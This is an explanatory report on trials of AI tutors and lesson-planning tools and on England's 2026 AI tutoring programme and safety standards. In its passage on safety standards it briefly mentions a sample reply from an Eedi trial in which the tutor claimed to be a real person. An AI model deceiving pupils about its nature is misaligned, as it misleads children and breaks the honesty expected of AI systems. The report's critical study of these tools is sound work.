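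The teacher introduced the aim of the lesson, and pupils then used Gemini in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think, and they swapped roles each lesson. Afterwards the teacher led a discussion and summed up. Teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts for pupils to type and put the beginnings of useful questions on the board. All the teachers had a day of training, including those whose classes did not use Gemini, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems.

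Pupils in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 standard deviations (SD) higher in maths at the end than those in the other classes. This would move a pupil ranked 50th out of 100 to about 40th. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

Google equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning, but by the EEF's table it would be about three months. Google's figure is higher because it is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where pupils often learn little in a school year. An English school that relied on Google's figure would therefore expect far too much.

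The result also depends on an adjustment for pupils' starting scores, without which the estimate is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable, because by chance the Guided Learning classes started about 0.17 SD behind, and it makes the comparison more precise. But a result that is significant only with the adjustment is less secure than the size of the trial suggests. Randomising 48 classes gives much less certainty than randomising 1,763 pupils individually, because pupils in a class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates.

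#### Who gained

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD increase in a pupil's starting level. The researchers estimate that a pupil who began one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a pupil who began one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that new educational technology often widens gaps in this way and says it wants to narrow them.

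A guided mode could plausibly have this effect anywhere. A question such as "What do you notice about the two angles?" helps a pupil who half knows the method, but a pupil who doesn't know what an angle is needs an explanation. Google suspects that weak reading and digital skills are also barriers. Its data offer little support for this about reading, since pupils' initial reading scores made no detectable difference to how much they gained.

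The gains also came entirely from grade 8, where the estimated effect was about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 pupils with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without it, but only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so this may well be chance. The difference between the grades is large and the researchers do not explain it, which is another reason not to expect Guided Learning to have an effect of 0.258 SD in any given class.

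#### How pupils used it

Use was unusually high. In the Guided Learning classes, 69% of pupils completed the 12 hours, and some classes did more than 24. Google estimates that completing the 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 SD. The calculation attributes the whole gain to the pupils who reached 12 hours, as if the others had gained nothing. A pupil who did 11 hours presumably learned something, so 0.380 is probably too high.

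Google also analysed the 113,344 messages that pupils and Gemini exchanged. Conversations aimed mainly at getting answers accounted for 25% of messages in the first week, 3% by the third week, and 5% over the whole trial. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1% of its messages and asked a guiding question in 76.4%.

This is encouraging because it suggests that pupils can get used to a chatbot that doesn't simply give them the answer. But they had little choice, since their accounts were locked to Guided Learning, they worked next to a partner, and a teacher was walking round the room. A Gemini model also sorted the messages, so Google was using one of its products to assess another.

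#### What caused the gain

The trial tested a whole way of teaching, as Google acknowledges. Unlike the other classes, the Guided Learning classes had a chatbot, new devices, work in pairs and a lesson plan built around discussion. Any of these might have helped. The researchers would have needed a third group of classes with the same lessons and devices but different software to isolate the effect of the chatbot, and a group using Gemini in standard mode to isolate the effect of the guidance.

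Many teachers taught both kinds of class. Google points out that if they carried good ideas from one to the other, the measured benefit would shrink. But they might also have put more work into the Gemini lessons, which would increase it. In focus groups, teachers described pupils rushing to class and pressing for more time with the tablets. Some of that excitement might fade over a full year, and English teenagers may never feel it about a tool they already have on their phones.

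Google ran the trial on its own product, and Google.org and the Gates Foundation helped to pay for it. To guard against bias, Fab AI led the evaluation, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and a separate consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote, ran and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the test questions covered material from the trial period and the rest covered broader maths. These steps make it hard for Google to have influenced the scores. However, the conditions were not typical, because Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, which may leave more room for a chatbot to help.

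### When pupils don't use the tutor

A common rule of thumb is that only about 5% of pupils use an educational technology product as much as its makers recommend. Guided chatbots seem especially likely to be underused, because they require effort when a pupil wants to be finished.

The clearest example is Khanmigo, the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a free website of lessons and exercises. *One Click Away* (2026), by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports a trial of it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The trial randomly assigned pupils with low maths scores to use Khan Academy in their daily remedial sessions, with Khanmigo set to coach them without giving answers. The comparison group used other digital maths programs and had small-group lessons with a teacher, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site.

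The Khan Academy pupils gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or about one month of progress by the EEF's table. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would add 0.14 SD. These results are respectable because the comparison group was also getting help, but AI seems to have contributed little to them. Barshay (2026) reported in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that access to Khanmigo did not improve results beyond what Khan Academy practice achieved alone.

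Pupils had to choose to ask Khanmigo for help, and they mostly didn't. Nearly all of them tried it at least once, but the researchers said that "engagement was thin", according to LA School Report. The same article describes a different AI tutoring programme, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, instead of completing the two half-hour sessions they were supposed to. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for keen pupils who wanted a good tutor, but that most pupils did not use it that way.

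Putting the AI tutor where pupils are already working may help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes another experiment in Hamilton County, in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils used NUMI, a maths practice platform that researchers had built for the study. The researchers randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor beside the exercises, while others had only videos, practice, feedback and worked solutions. The pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right.

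That trade-off could help or harm learning. A pupil who finishes eight problems and understands them may learn more than one who rushes through twelve, but practice also works through repetition. The right way to find out is to test pupils again later, on both practised and unpractised material, and the researchers did so after a week.

### Two studies with opposite results

In October 2026 Jing Liu, an education researcher at the University of Maryland, released two seemingly contradictory studies of AI tutors. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu wanted them to appear together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad.

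The more encouraging study followed 6,000 pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose schools introduced a maths practice website, Goblins, in 2025–26. Teachers set the problems, and an AI tutor gave step-by-step help by text, by speech or on a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end maths test in the style of a state-wide one than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equated this with about three extra months of learning, though the EEF's table would convert it to two.

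Nobody assigned pupils to Goblins at random, so the users may simply have been keener on maths. The figures for use are more informative. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, far more than the usual 5%. Liu thinks speech helped, since pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and several other languages. Teachers' control over the problems may have mattered too. Goblins succeeded in getting many pupils to do a little, but only 6% used the site for half an hour a week.

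The other study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial of an AI assistant that the University of Maryland had built for its students. It included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose half the instructors to add the assistant to their courses. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on each instructor's course materials.

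In comparisons between classes taking the same course, students with access had final grades 0.37 SD lower than those without. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. If true, these results would be alarming for any institution about to give its students a chatbot.

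The losses are hard to attribute to the chatbot because so few students used it, as Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argued in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026). Only about 15% of the students with access tried the chatbot, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole loss came from the users, their scores would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take a student from the middle of a hundred classmates to last place. A few questions to a chatbot could not plausibly cause a drop that large.

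Something other than direct use would have to explain most of the loss. Having an official assistant might have changed how instructors taught, or encouraged students to use other chatbots, which they could do anyway. Chance is also a serious possibility, because with only 15 instructors on each side, a few who marked strictly or set fewer online quizzes could shift the averages a long way. The estimated loss of grades was smaller in the full sample, which has more instructors but less closely matched courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, put it at 0.29 SD, significant only by a looser standard than usual.

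The trial also provides almost no evidence about guided modes. The assistant had one, but it was off by default, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors ended the term with it on. The instructors had volunteered for a trial of an AI tutor, so this suggests that default settings matter a great deal. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

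The university has not extended the assistant to all its students. Jennifer King Rice, its provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings. Her summary is fairer than the abstract, which suggests that an AI tutor may displace other learning activities.

A later trial at more universities had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that students learned more with AI tools their own instructors had designed. It found no significant effect on engagement (−0.07 SD, with a range from −0.35 to 0.20). The courses measured engagement in different ways, from attendance to time spent online, so the comparison with Maryland is only rough. Still, Maryland's fall of 0.90 SD is far outside that range, which makes it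 less likely that AI tutors generally cause students to withdraw from their courses.

### How the trials compare

| Trial | Students | How they came to use the AI | Length | Measure of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Eedi, UK | 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 | Automatically after a mistake, with a tutor checking each message | Seven weeks | First question on the next topic |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older | In lessons that a teacher planned and led | Eight weeks | Separate maths test |
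| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Low-scoring pupils in 18 middle schools | By choosing to ask for help during maths practice | Two school years | Maths achievement, by term |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | By choice, mostly in direct-answer mode | One term | Final course grades |

In the two trials with the best results for AI, pupils could hardly avoid using it. In the Khanmigo and Maryland trials, students had to seek it out, and most used it little or not at all. These few trials differ in many other ways, but the difference in use is a convincing explanation for the difference in results, because pupils can't learn from a tutor they don't use. A disappointing average can therefore come from a poor tutor or an unused one, and researchers need records of use to tell which.

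The comparison groups differed as well as the tools. Pupils without Khanmigo in Tennessee had other software and small-group teaching, while the comparison pupils in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a system short of qualified teachers. The same chatbot would probably show a larger effect in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee, so the gap between 0.07 SD and 0.258 SD does not measure how much better Gemini is than Khanmigo.

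The results also depend on how each study measured learning. In Sierra Leone, pupils with and without Gemini sat the same separate maths test, while Eedi's measure was a single question on the next topic. The Maryland study used course grades, which can include coursework that students did with AI. Of the trials of school pupils described here, only the NUMI experiment planned a fixed gap (one week) between the practice and the test.

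None of these trials randomly assigned pupils to either a guided or a standard mode of the same chatbot. The good results from Sierra Leone and the first Eedi trial therefore show that guided AI can work well under supervision, but not that the guidance caused those results. Both trials also took place in lesson time. A pupil doing maths homework alone at home has no tutor or teacher to notice when the questions have gone on too long or when the pupil has switched to a chatbot that just gives the answer.

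## The government's plans for AI tutoring in England, 2026

On 26 January 2026, the Department for Education announced that schools in England would have access to AI tutors by the end of 2027 (*450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). Several of the trials above had not yet reported. The department wants the tools to give poorer pupils the kind of one-to-one help that richer families buy from private tutors.

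The department's figure of 450,000 is the number of pupils who could use the tools each year, not a forecast of how many will learn more. In January the department based it on pupils in Years 9 to 11 who receive free school meals. By April the programme covered only Years 9 and 10, but the figure had not changed. If each year group has about the same number of pupils receiving free school meals, the total for two year groups would be about 300,000.

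The April press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring*, announced £300,000 each for up to eight companies. Their tools will cover English, maths, science and modern foreign languages. They should adapt to each pupil, follow the national curriculum and show teachers where pupils are struggling. Every bidder had to explain how its product would benefit disadvantaged pupils.

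### The companies and their progress

In mid-June 2026 the government chose Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything, Medly AI and Zero Gravity, as Kenney reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* reports that Pearson, which publishes textbooks and runs exams, is working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Eedi is the maths platform from the UK trials described earlier.

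Google left within weeks, and PA Consulting took its place. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) quotes the government as saying that it would be wrong to offer one supplier "different, more preferable terms". This suggests that Google had asked for such terms, but the company did not reply to questions. That summer the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was running the programme with the Department for Education. It was not clear at the time who would manage the programme afterwards.

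The contracts pay for research and prototypes. The government would buy any finished tools separately, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the official contract notice. The companies will own their prototypes, while the government will own the quality standard that they develop together and will share it with other companies. The notice describes the AI tutors already on sale as "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base".

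Ministers had said that teacher-supervised testing in schools would begin in summer 2026. In July the government's programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, still listed the project's phase as "Discovery" and said the companies would spend the coming year improving their products with partner schools. The government does not appear to have published any results from pupils yet.

At the end of the pilot, the companies will report on their own tools' impact. These reports will be weak evidence for a national decision, because the companies have an interest in good results. According to the programme page, there will also be rigorous trials, some of them through the EdTech Testbed, a scheme worth up to £23 million for testing technology in schools and colleges. The EEF announced in *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* that it is a partner in the Testbed.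 These trials would be much more useful than the companies' reports, provided they finish before the government decides what to buy.

### The government's case

The government's main argument for AI tutoring is about inequality. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils achieved at least a grade 5, or "strong pass", in both GCSE English and maths in 2024–25, compared with 52.8% of other pupils. Private tutoring can cost hundreds or thousands of pounds a year, so the families of the pupils who most need extra help often cannot afford it.

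The department also cites the EEF's finding that one-to-one tuition adds about five months of progress. In the studies behind that figure, a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult worked with the pupil. The EEF found that tuition worked best in sessions of about half an hour, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. An adult who turns up at a set time can keep a pupil working for that long. Khanmigo could not do this in the Tennessee trial, where most pupils hardly used it. The five-month figure is therefore a benchmark for AI tutors and does not predict how much progress pupils will make with them.

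Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior civil servant, made a more modest case, telling MPs that the government had seen "quite promising evidence" for good AI tutors and for AI that supports human ones. She said the tools would mainly help outside lessons, for example with homework, and that the government would not go ahead if they did not work.

The planned tests differ from the planned use because pupils will first try the tools with a teacher in charge, but will often do their homework alone.

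### Calls for evidence and for human tutors

Tutoring charities and researchers did not reject the plan, but most wanted better evidence. Becky Francis of the EEF said AI had potential but the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". Jen Fox, who runs the charity Action Tutoring, welcomed the investment and said that a fair education system "requires more than just tools; it requires evidence". Susannah Hardyman of Impetus, the charity that helped set up the EEF, thought AI could bring parts of tutoring to more pupils if human tutors and teachers kept those pupils engaged and earned their trust.

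The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, was more critical. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, objected that the plan did not guarantee that an educator would be involved when a child used the tool. Teachers might help to design it, he said, but that is different from helping the child to learn. The association's president, John Nichols, said that one classroom teacher could not read every conversation and might miss a child telling the chatbot about abuse or another danger. The association wanted smaller tests before a national launch.

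Tutors have a financial interest in this argument, but the first Eedi trial gives it some support, because human tutors in the trial sometimes had to stop the AI from asking too many questions. The Cambridge study also suggests that AI is not yet a full replacement for one-to-one human tuition. Neither study shows that AI tutoring is worse than no tutoring, and many of the pupils in question currently have no tutoring.

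Ben Williamson, an education researcher, has the more basic objection that the government's plan moves from prototype to pilot to national use as if national use were already decided, according to a summary by Downes (2026) in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*. Williamson would like a wider public debate about whether schools should use AI tutors at all. A trial cannot settle that question, but its results could inform the debate.

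### What the safety standards require

The Department for Education updated its safety standards for AI products in schools a week before it announced the tutoring programme. Its *Generative AI* (2026) sets out these standards, which are guidance for companies and can also help schools choose products. Companies in the tutoring programme must meet them.

A new section on cognitive development deals with the problem the EEF is studying. A product that pupils use should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. Instead, it should:

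- ask the pupil to try a first step or explain what they already understand
- begin with hints or part of the method, and add detail gradually
- show the full solution only after a genuine attempt
- make it harder to switch from tutoring to a mode that gives full answers, or require a teacher's approval

In the earlier example of the £48 jacket, a chatbot would break these rules if it immediately divided 48 by 0.8. It could follow them by first asking what percentage of the old price was left, and could still show the full working later.

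Under the standards, products should also show teachers how often pupils let the AI do their thinking. Signs of this include clicking a button to reveal the solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer. These records could be useful, but they will contain mistakes. A pupil who pastes in a paragraph may have written it in another document, and a pupil who types out a chatbot's answer from their phone will seem to have done the work.

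Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson said in January that the standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development" (Department for Education, *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*). This claim is too strong, partly because the earlier trials gave mixed results on withholding answers. Weaker pupils gained least from guided AI in Sierra Leone and may need to see a complete example first, but the standards allow this only in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier work. The EEF's science revision trial should provide better evidence on whether guidance helps.

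Under other standards, products should have time limits that pupils cannot bypass, and should avoid flattery, deception and characters that seem human. The first Eedi trial's sample reply about being a real person would break these standards if no tutor were checking the messages. Goblins would probably have to drop its cartoon teachers, even though they may have encouraged pupils to use it.

### Who checks the products

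Few products may meet these standards now. Just after the standards were published, Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns on how organisations use data, welcomed them but suspected that many tools in schools fell short (Davies, 2026, *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*). At a discussion that month, one participant said that no product on the market would pass. Davies was one of the speakers there, so the two opinions may not be independent, and neither came with a test of products.

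The government has been slow to turn the standards into enforceable rules. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the government rejected attempts to add clear standards for classroom technology to its schools bill and would only "consider consulting" on certification. By October 2026 ministers had committed to a consultation, but Schools Week's *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (2026) found no date for the scheme and no detail of its requirements. The Department for Education has since opened the consultation.

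The government is also developing benchmarks, which are sets of sample classroom conversations with rules for scoring an AI model's replies. Models would have to reach a minimum score before schools tried them. A benchmark could screen out models that make mistakes or respond badly to a child in distress, but it cannot show whether pupils learn anything, because it tests only the model.

A pilot of another kind of check, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, has already had discouraging results. The EdTech Evidence Board, which the department funds and the Chartered College of Teaching runs, asked companies for evidence that their products worked. A panel of trained reviewers judged the evidence against set criteria, according to the college's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026).

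In September, Lucas (2026) reported in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* that many firms made claims about their products, but most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate". The pilot covered only a few companies, and education technology in general rather than just AI. Companies with no evidence had little reason to take part, so the evidence across the whole market may be weaker.

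### Parliament and the teachers' union

The Commons Education Committee, a group of MPs that examines the department's work, opened an inquiry into AI in education in February 2026. Education Business' *New inquiry on technology's role in education launched* reports that the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, warned of the risks of introducing the technology without a way to evaluate it. The committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026) lists three public hearings between July and October, whose witnesses include exam boards, the exams regulator, a teachers' union and neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore.

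Parliament's research office for science and technology, POST, has also published a briefing on AI and children's learning. POST found some evidence that AI can help with engagement, feedback and writing, but little research in English schools and hardly any on long-term effects. It says researchers have not yet established whether AI increases cognitive offloading in education. This is cautious, given that a quarter of the pupils in the National Literacy Trust's survey said they usually copied AI's homework answers, but some of them might have copied from classmates or websites before. POST considers the main gap to be a lack of studies that follow pupils for long enough to distinguish immediate improvements in their work from lasting improvements in their thinking.

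Two days after the government announced its tutoring plan, the National Education Union, a teachers' union, and Demos, a think tank, held the January discussion that Davies attended. Their report, *Exploring the emerging impacts of children's use of AI in education* (2026), says participants broadly agreed that the risks to learning outweighed the benefits under current regulation, though some saw benefits for disabled pupils and those learning English. They wanted independent checks before schools bought products, and thought developers rather than teachers should be responsible for meeting the standards.

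One participant feared that wealthy parents would keep paying for human tutors while poorer children got AI. The government hopes for the opposite, but both outcomes depend on how well the tools work. An effective AI tutor could narrow the gap between richer and poorer pupils even if a human tutor were better, as long as poorer pupils used it and would otherwise have had no tutor. The report records invited experts' opinions, so it is better evidence of what worries people in the field than of how often those problems occur.

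### The timetable

| | Government's tutoring programme | EEF's research |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Government chooses eight companies | EEF opens its £2.5 million research fund |
| Autumn 2026 | Companies develop tools with partner schools | EEF announces three trials and invites schools to join |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Development with schools due to continue | Trials take place in schools |
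| Second half of 2027 | Tools due to reach schools by the end of the year | Earliest likely findings |

The EEF may therefore publish its findings only shortly before the tools arrive. Buying software for schools across the country takes time, so the government may have to choose products, or at least decide what they should do, before it knows the results.

The EEF's trials will not test the government's tools. The chatbots the EEF has named belong to Google, which has left the government's programme, and Microsoft, which was never chosen for it. The results could still help the government decide whether AI tutors should withhold answers and whether they are worth using for homework. The government will need separate trials of Pearson's and Eedi's new tutors to find out whether they work, each with a comparison group and a test that pupils take without AI.

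## The EEF's earlier AI trials and its June 2026 call for research

Before its trials of AI with pupils, the EEF paid for two large trials of whether AI helps teachers plan lessons faster. In both, the teachers with AI spent less time planning, but they used the tool less as the weeks went by. The EEF opened its fund for research on pupils in June 2026, a few months before it published the second trial's results.

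### Science teachers and ChatGPT

In December 2023 the EEF and the Hg Foundation, a charity that helps under-represented groups into technology jobs, commissioned the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) to test ChatGPT with science teachers. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) reported on 259 teachers of Years 7 and 8 (pupils aged 11 to 13) in 68 schools, who took part for ten weeks in summer 2024.

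NFER randomly chose 34 schools whose teachers would prepare lessons with ChatGPT, using an online guide from the consultancy Bain & Company. Teachers in the other 34 schools had to avoid all generative AI when preparing these lessons. Assigning whole schools rather than individual teachers was sensible, because science teachers in the same school often share slides and quizzes, which would have mixed the two groups' work.

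The teachers recorded their planning time in a weekly diary. In weeks six to ten, a typical teacher without AI spent 81.5 minutes a week preparing for these classes, while a typical teacher with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes, about 25 minutes (31%) less.

This is a large saving from modest use. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the average teacher taught these year groups for about five hours a week and used ChatGPT for about a third of the lessons. At the comparison group's average rate, a third of the week's lessons would take about 27 minutes to prepare. To produce the saving, ChatGPT would have had to remove nearly all of that work, unless teachers used it for lessons that needed more preparation than usual. They probably did. But they also knew which group they were in and reported their own hours, so some of the saving may come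 from how they filled in the diary.

A panel of science teachers ranked a sample of the lesson materials without knowing how their colleagues had made them, and found no difference in quality. But teachers sent in fewer materials than NFER had hoped and chose which ones to send, presumably their best. The EEF's *Teachers using ChatGPT* advised caution about the finding for the same reason. The trial also did not test pupils, so it cannot show whether they learned as much from the lessons.

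Teachers used ChatGPT less often as the trial went on, although 78% of those in the ChatGPT group said they would keep using it for some lessons. Teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time. Poet and Aston point out that these teachers may also find it harder to check ChatGPT's output for mistakes.

### Primary teachers and Aila

Aila is a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lessons and teaching materials. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities. The teacher then develops the plan by chatting with Aila. According to an official description, *Oak National Academy Aila Oak's AI lesson assistant*, the software also searches Oak's existing lessons for similar ones, which the teacher can use as a starting point.

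NFER tested Aila for ten weeks in autumn 2025 with teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11. Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reported the results on 6 October 2026, the day they came out. According to the EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*, the trial involved 464 teachers in 108 schools. Teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, about 49 minutes (24%) less than the comparison group's three hours and 19 minutes.

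As with ChatGPT, use declined during the trial. The EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that 81% of the Aila group tried it at least once, but they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. Many preferred other AI tools. Fewer than one in five felt Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Its lesson materials were no worse than the comparison group's.

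A saving of 24% is hard to explain if teachers used Aila for only 7% of lessons. If every lesson took the same time to prepare, removing all the work for 7% of them would save 7% of the time. The EEF points out that Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which teachers rarely need to do. These lessons presumably take much longer to prepare, but they would have to account for at least 24% of all preparation time to explain the whole saving. Teachers who used Aila more often saved more time, which suggests that at least part of the effect is real. But frequent users may have differed from the rest in other ways, and again the teachers reported their own hours.

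Both trials have a "high" security rating, which means the EEF is very confident in the results. That confidence is reasonable for the difference between the groups' recorded hours, but it is less clear how such limited use of Aila produced that difference.

The EEF also asked whether some AI tools encourage teachers to hand over all of their planning, and how that might affect their expertise. For example, a new teacher who always lets Aila choose the order of ideas in a lesson gets less practice at choosing it. The EEF has the same concern about pupils, and neither trial measured it.

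### Why the two savings are not comparable

The figures of 69% for ChatGPT and 76% for Aila don't establish that ChatGPT saves more time, because the comparison groups followed different rules. Comparison teachers in the ChatGPT trial had to avoid all generative AI, while those in the Aila trial had to avoid only Aila and could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The 69% therefore reflects the difference between having ChatGPT and having no AI, while the 76% reflects what Aila adds to whatever AI tools teachers already use.

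For example, suppose a week's planning takes 200 minutes without AI, and the comparison teachers in the Aila trial had cut this to 180 minutes with other chatbots. Teachers using Aila would spend 76% of 180 minutes, or about 137 minutes, which is 68% of the original 200. Aila would then save about as much time as ChatGPT did. If the other chatbots saved the comparison teachers no time, planning with Aila would take 76% of the time it takes without AI.

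A different rule could have made Aila look better than it is. Teachers in both groups agreed not to look for new materials on Oak's website, but those with Aila could still get Oak's lessons through the assistant. Comparison teachers who normally relied on the website may have needed longer to find or make replacements. The two trials also covered different subjects and ages, so their results don't show which tool saves more time.

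The rules probably changed because teachers took up AI so quickly. Very few of the science teachers had regularly used it to plan lessons before their trial, but by August 2024, 57% of teachers in a poll that Poet and Aston cite said they used some form of AI for school work. A ban on all AI would have made the comparison teachers in the Aila trial less like ordinary teachers.

A comparison with the tools that staff already have is more useful to a headteacher deciding whether to adopt Aila. But to find out whether AI harms learning, researchers need some pupils who do not use it. If pupils in both groups copy answers from a chatbot, the harm could be similar in both and the trial would not detect it.

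The EEF's next trial with teachers, in further education and sixth form colleges, will also let the comparison group use AI. It will test the Behavioural Insights Team's short guide to Microsoft Copilot. According to the EEF, some subject departments will receive the guide in February 2027, while others will carry on as usual until the trial ends on 1 June. All the teachers must have access to Copilot through their college, so the trial will mainly measure the effect of the guide. If both groups save the same amount of time, the guide will have added little, though Copilot may still be useful.

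Departments in the same college may be in different groups, so teachers could pass the guide to colleagues who are not supposed to have it. Each college will receive £100 if its teachers do not do this.

### The review of technology for disadvantaged pupils

The EEF had also commissioned a review of how educational technology affects pupils, with a focus on those from poorer families. The EEF's *EdTech interventions for disadvantaged pupils* summarises the results, which were published in July 2025. Technology improved learning on average, but disadvantaged pupils benefited less. The EEF concluded that technology could widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils, even if both groups learn more.

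This is a reasonable warning but weak evidence about chatbots. Most of the studies tested older products, such as maths programs that adjust the difficulty of their questions. Disadvantaged pupils may also have used different products from those in the other studies, which could partly explain the smaller benefit.

The review identified nine groups of features behind effective technology, including feedback, adaptive teaching and support for pupils working together. In October 2026 the EEF turned the findings into a guide for developers, which advises them to prioritise preventing the gap from widening.

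### What the EEF asked researchers to study

On 8 June 2026 the EEF invited research teams to apply for its new fund of up to £2.5 million. The call's definition of cognitive offloading covers thinking "that would otherwise be undertaken by the learner", so the same request to a chatbot can be offloading for one pupil and not for another. Asking Gemini to check an essay is offloading if the pupil would otherwise have reread it, but not if the pupil would never have reread it, in which case they may gain some useful feedback. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how similar pupils work without AI.

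The Education Endowment Foundation hoped to learn which kinds of thinking schools should protect and which they could let AI support. Its examples of harm included relying too much on AI and getting too little challenge.

#### Why ages 13 to 15

Studies had to involve pupils in England aged 13 to 15. The EEF gave three reasons for this:

- Much of the existing research involves university students.
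- Pupils of this age are above the age of digital consent, at which children can agree to an online service's use of their data without a parent.
- Year 11 pupils are preparing for GCSEs, which would make a long study difficult.

These are good practical reasons, but the choice leaves out younger pupils, who may have more basic knowledge still to learn, and the year in which pupils may be most tempted to use AI for revision.

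#### Which AI tools

The EEF asked researchers to study general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rather than AI tutors and other products made for education. It hoped the results would then apply more widely, and said it was gathering evidence on specialist products elsewhere. The three trials therefore do not include the tutoring tools that the government is funding.

The call did allow the study modes of general chatbots. These are available to ordinary users, so they fit the EEF's aim better than a tutor that only some schools buy. But each study mode has its own instructions, which the company can change at any time, so a result for Gemini's Guided Learning in 2027 may not apply to ChatGPT's study mode, or even to Guided Learning a year later.

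Researchers' use of the chatbots also had to comply with the Department for Education's safety standards, which say that products for pupils should not give full answers by default. This makes standard mode awkward to study, because researchers have to give some pupils a chatbot that provides direct answers to find out whether those answers harm learning.

#### What to measure, and when

Each study's main outcome had to be "proximal", meaning close to what pupils had used the AI for. For example, if pupils used a chatbot to learn about photosynthesis, the researchers might test their understanding of photosynthesis rather than wait for their GCSE grades. The EEF was especially interested in knowledge, understanding of key concepts, problem-solving and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Studies could also measure motivation, resilience and pupils' belief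 in their own ability.

The EEF noted that earlier studies had often relied on tests tied to a particular product and taken soon after pupils used it. Such tests make an effect easier to detect, but the EEF also asked researchers to address medium- and long-term effects, in case an early gain disappeared or turned into a loss. One option was to run a short experiment, then later check what pupils remembered and how much they still used AI.

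Such a check becomes harder to interpret as time passes, because pupils in the comparison group can use chatbots freely once the experiment ends, so the groups may become more alike. The Education Endowment Foundation accepted this and said it preferred useful signs of lasting learning to perfect experimental control. That was sensible, because a study that insisted on perfect control could follow pupils for only a short time.

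All the studies had to collect data on pupils' previous experience of AI. Pupils who have copied from ChatGPT for two years may use a guided chatbot differently from pupils who have never used a chatbot. The EEF suggested that some teams might also analyse pupils' conversations with the chatbot, which would show what work pupils had it do for them.

### How the EEF chose the teams

In its call, the EEF required strong evidence of cause and effect and warned that purely descriptive or correlational studies were unlikely to be selected, so another survey like the National Literacy Trust's would have had little chance. Experiments could take place in schools or laboratories, and researchers could randomise schools, classes or individual pupils.

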